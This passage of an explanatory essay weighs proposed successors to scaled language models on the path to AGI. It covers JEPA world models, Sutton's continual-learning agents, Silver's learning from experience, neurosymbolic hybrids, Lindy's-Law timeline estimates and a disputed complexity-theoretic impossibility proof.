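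Delong Chen and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, made a fairer comparison between designs. They trained two systems to describe images and video, using the same vision network and data. One produced text token by token, while the other predicted a representation of the text's meaning. The second did better with half as many trainable weights. This result passes the missing-part test for tasks such as captioning and classification, but it doesn't show that the design would be better at programming or mathematics, where language models are strongest.

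### Whether language models already have world models

Predicting the next word can itself produce a model of the world. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers. When they edited those numbers to change a piece, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board.

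Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It gave valid routes almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets, some passing over others. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its success rate fell to 67%. A text predictor can evidently learn an accurate internal model, but it can also do well on ordinary cases with an inaccurate one. Training on more varied journeys improved the map, as a defender of scaling would expect.

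LeCun's argument about blur also applies less well to text. A language model gives a separate probability to each possible token, so it can give "black" and "white" high probabilities without giving "grey" one. Even for video, systems that generate pixels have done better than the argument suggests. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) creates scenes that a user can walk through and that stay consistent for several minutes. LeCun can reply that a scene can look convincing without accurately showing what an action would do.

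AMI Labs wants to apply world models beyond the physical world. The publication Transformer gives the example of breaking a goal, such as launching in a new market, into steps and smaller steps, which language models still have trouble doing on long tasks. Success at this kind of planning would be a much stronger reason to replace them, but JEPA's published successes are still mainly in vision and simple robot control.

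### Agents that learn from their own experience

Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argued that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Defenders of scaling often cite it, but Sutton thinks language models depend too heavily on people because their knowledge comes from human text. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from what happens to them.

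Much of Sutton's work uses temporal-difference learning, which he and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. An agent estimates how much reward it can expect from its present situation and corrects the estimate as soon as it reaches the next one:

new V(now) = V(now) + step × [reward + V(next) − V(now)]

V is the expected future reward. Suppose a chess program values its position at 0.5, makes a move that brings no immediate reward, and values the next position at 0.7. With a step size of 0.1, it adds a tenth of the difference to its first estimate, raising it to 0.52 without waiting for the game to end. The difference is the learning signal, and Transformer notes that neuroscientists later found the same kind of signal in the brain's dopamine system.

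In 2025 Sutton described a fuller design called OaK, for "options and knowledge". The agent picks out features of its experience and sets itself the task of bringing each one about. A household robot, for example, might set itself the task of opening a door. The agent learns a way of behaving, called an option, that achieves the task, and then learns to predict what using that option leads to. It can plan with the option as a single step and use the results to find new features. Sutton acknowledged that the design needs networks that can learn reliably for as long as they run, which researchers don't yet have.

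In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two founders defend this with what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge will always be approximate, so it has to keep updating. They think training on synthetic data is "a big mistake", and Sutton estimates that language models cover about a quarter of intelligence. He also says the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", a claim that goes well beyond the published evidence for large models.

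Oak Lab aims to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Reading a bit from the fast memory beside an AI chip takes about 4 trillionths of a joule. At one byte per weight, reading all the weights once would take about 32 joules, which is all the energy the system could use in 1.6 seconds, and that excludes arithmetic. The lab would need a network that uses only a few of its weights at a time, or very different hardware.

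Researchers have made some progress towards learning in this way. Mohamed Elsayed and colleagues at the University of Alberta (2024) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, with each agent learning from an experience once and then discarding it. Earlier agents of this kind usually became unstable unless they stored old experiences and replayed them. The new agents learned about as quickly as those trained with standard methods, though the tasks were far simpler than office work.

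David Silver, another of Sutton's former students, led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and left in early 2026 to start the company Ineffable Intelligence. His work has produced the most impressive results in favour of learning from experience. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without any human games, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), Silver and Sutton also cite AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker.

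Go and formal proofs suit this method because a computer can check the results with little computation. Few other activities allow such checks, and the big world hypothesis itself implies that simulators won't provide them. More chips also wouldn't shorten the wait for rewards that take months to arrive.

Defenders of scaling can add that language models already learn from experience during reinforcement learning. Pretraining on human text gives them an enormous head start. If a working program is 50 tokens long and each token comes from a vocabulary of 1,000, a random guess has a 1 in 10^150 chance of producing it. An agent that knew nothing would get no reward to learn from, while a pretrained model might succeed on its third attempt. Silver and Sutton's best answer is that human knowledge could limit how far a system goes, as it seems to have done in Go. That is plausible for superhuman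 performance, but it is a weaker reason to discard human text when the goal is to match people.

### Neural networks combined with symbols

Gary Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, facts or programs. A rule contains variables, so it applies to cases that weren't among the examples. The rule "copy each digit" works on odd numbers even if every example was even. His small networks failed to generalise in this way. Marcus wants to use neural networks for perception and other fuzzy judgements, and symbols for reliable reasoning and a lasting store of facts.

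AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine starts from the facts in a geometry problem and derives everything it can. If that doesn't produce a proof, the language model adds a point or line to the diagram, and the engine tries again. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for instance, the language model adds the midpoint of the third side. The line from the opposite corner to that point splits the triangle into two with matching sides, which lets the engine prove that the angles are equal.

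The previous best program had solved 10 of 30 olympiad problems. The new engine solved 14 by itself, 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the trained language model. GPT-4 alone solved none. The symbolic engine was clearly essential at that time, but the language model improved its results more than the hand-written rules did.

Scaled-up language models then caught up in mathematics. In 2024, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry together scored 28 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal standard. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, a gold-medal standard, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a symbolic engine. The problems change every year, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the 2025 results are the best counterexample to the claim that such problems need explicit symbols outside the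 network.

Marcus replies that the leading systems are already hybrids. A language model with tools can multiply 48,273 by 91,846 by writing a line of code, which an ordinary program runs to get the exact answer, 4,433,681,958. In 2025 he argued that models such as o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated neurosymbolic AI because they did much better with tools. xAI reported that Grok 4's score on a very hard set of academic questions rose from about 25% to 39% with tools. But the tools included web search, so part of the gain came from looking things up.

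Marcus is right about the finished system, because the program follows explicit rules and the network doesn't. It is less clear that this counts against scaling. The network learned to write the code through the usual training, and a person who uses a calculator hasn't acquired a new kind of mind. In AlphaGeometry, people built the engine, which did more than half of the work alone. In a tool-using language model, by contrast, the network decides what to compute, writes the program and interprets the result, so the model is a fairly small extension of the current design.

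Marcus's stronger claim is that reliable reasoning needs symbols that a neural network can't supply. Researchers could test this by giving language models arithmetic and logic problems without tools. The claim would hold if larger models kept making errors at about the same rate. So far the errors have become rarer, though language models are still unreliable at long multiplication without tools or written steps.

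### What the proposed designs keep

| Proposal | What it keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA | Neural networks, often transformers; learning by small corrections; pretraining on large amounts of data | Predicts representations instead of tokens or pixels, and plans by comparing imagined actions |
| Oak Lab | Neural networks; learning mostly by small corrections | Learns from its own experience, with no separate training stage |
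| Silver's approach | Neural networks; reinforcement learning; large amounts of compute | Makes human data much less important |
| Neurosymbolic AI | A neural network for part of the work | Adds explicit rules, facts or programs |

The first three designs keep the core of the current paradigm. LeCun and Sutton want to replace language models but still build AGI with machine learning. Only some neurosymbolic designs would move most of the reasoning out of the learned network. V-JEPA 2 improved as its developers trained it on more video and gave it more weights, so LeCun's design could start another round of scaling if it succeeds.

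### How long a new design would take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander disputes the common view that AGI must be far away if it needs a new design. He treats AI methods as a family tree. Today's chatbots share a recent ancestor in the transformer of 2017, an older one in the deep learning of about 2010, and a much older one in the multi-layer networks of 1967. He asks which of these ancestors AGI would share.

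He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is a neural network, and will probably use deep learning. On that view, the new design would branch off between 2010 and 2017. LeCun's proposal fits this view well, but Marcus's fits only partly because it combines deep learning with something from another branch.

Alexander then estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something's expected future is about as long as its past. One common version gives the chance that the next advance arrives within *s* years, if the last one came *t* years ago, as:

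chance = s / (t + s)

For an advance as large as the transformer, *t* is 9. The chance is therefore 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 9/18, or 50%, within nine. Applying the same formula to other branches gives:

| As large as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 0.7 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
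| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander uses the 25% figures for the transformer and deep learning, three to five years, and points out that people who expect language models to reach AGI think it will take about that long. He concludes only that doubting language models is no reason to dismiss AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance like the transformer, so it supports uncertainty at least as much as it supports a short wait.

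The result depends heavily on which row applies. Someone who thinks the mistake lies in deep learning itself would use a later row and get a much longer estimate. The formula also covers any advance of that size, which might not be the one AGI needs. If AGI needed two separate advances as large as the transformer, and each independently had a 50% chance of arriving within nine years, the chance of having both by then would be 25%.

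Alexander raises and answers two objections. The first is that the easiest discoveries may already have been made. He replies that the number of researchers has grown very quickly, and he expects AI to help them. The second is that it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. He replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and a new design could use existing data centres.

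The second reply works better for some designs than for others. A JEPA can train on stored video with today's chips. An agent that learns from real-world experience can't gain ten years of it in a month, however large the data centre. A new design may also start out worse than the old one, and someone has to fund it until it improves.

He also argues that new designs have usually let scaling continue after an old one stopped giving good returns. In his view, companies have little reason to risk a change while language models keep improving. If progress stalled, they would spend a few months trying proposals they already had and then continue from the same point. This seems to understate the difficulty of switching. Nobody knows whether any of the existing proposals would work at that scale, and a few months is a short time to find out. Companies also aren't waiting for progress to stall,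 since Transformer reports that several leading developers are already working on world models.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised a problem described by Steven Byrnes, who argues that later training can't turn a system trained to imitate people into a true continual learner. If he is right, companies might have to start again instead of building on language models. One reader replied that language models no longer learn only by imitation, and that continual learning is held back more by cost than by technical limits. A company whose copy of a model had learned on the job would lose that learning when the developer released a better model. That explains why developers might not hurry, but it doesn't answer Byrnes, because no one has shown that the technical part is easy.

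Another reader considered a continual learner that needs 100 times as many lessons as a person. If a person learns a task from 5 to 10 demonstrations, the machine would need 500 to 1,000, which no employer would accept. The right design could therefore exist for some time before it was useful, which adds to Alexander's estimate. It could also become useful quite suddenly once it learned more efficiently.

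### A proof that learning can't produce human-like behaviour

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues mathematically that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. An intractable problem can be solved in principle, but the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody can solve large cases. If this argument is right, neither scaling nor a new design will produce AGI soon.

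They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any method to find a program that behaves similarly. The program has to satisfy:

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

A(s) is what the program does in situation *s*, B_s is the set of things a person might do there, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the chance that a random guess is right. The extra amount ε(n) can be tiny, such as 1/n², where *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. If half of all behaviours are acceptable and *n* is 100, the program needs to be right only 50.01% of the time.

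The proof connects this task to another one, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each pairing a string of bits with a 0 or a 1. Either a short, fast program predicts that digit perfectly from the string, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast solutions to a huge family of problems that mathematicians believe have none.

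If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat guessing, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and if repeated attempts failed, almost certainly none would exist. She would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists, and that current AI systems look human-like only because people don't test them hard enough.

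*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern, but Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, so it could succeed there and fail on the artificial examples without contradiction. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

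He shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels on photographs in ImageNet". Every step stays the same, so the proof would also show that networks can't learn to label those photographs, which they have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Human behaviour is highly structured. A chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, and people's sentences mostly follow a grammar. Learning methods also have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. Image networks, for example, work well partly because their design suits natural pictures. A valid proof would need to describe human behaviour precisely and show that no practical method has biases that suit it.

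One way to repair the argument is to say that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. With pen and paper they write down intermediate steps, and a model given those steps has an easier task. If the data omits those steps, the task may become unfair. For example, failing to predict a message encrypted with a secret random key wouldn't make a learner less intelligent.

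This objection seems to refute the proof, but not every doubt about AGI. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Van Rooij and Guest have nevertheless made a stronger version of the original claim since his reply. They write in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* that the sun would die out before machine learning produced AGI, although they accept in a footnote that AI may mimic people on narrowly defined tasks.

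People who want to replace language models can't use the proof to support their own designs. It allows Dr. Ingenia any method, including ones nobody has invented, so a JEPA that learned human-like behaviour from video would face the same barrier as a transformer that learned it from text. Oak Lab's agents learn from rewards and don't try to copy people, but they would still need some experience of human behaviour to learn a language or local customs. Children learn both from a few years of examples, presumably because they are born with inductive biases that suit the task, and the proof doesn't rule out a machine with suitable biases.
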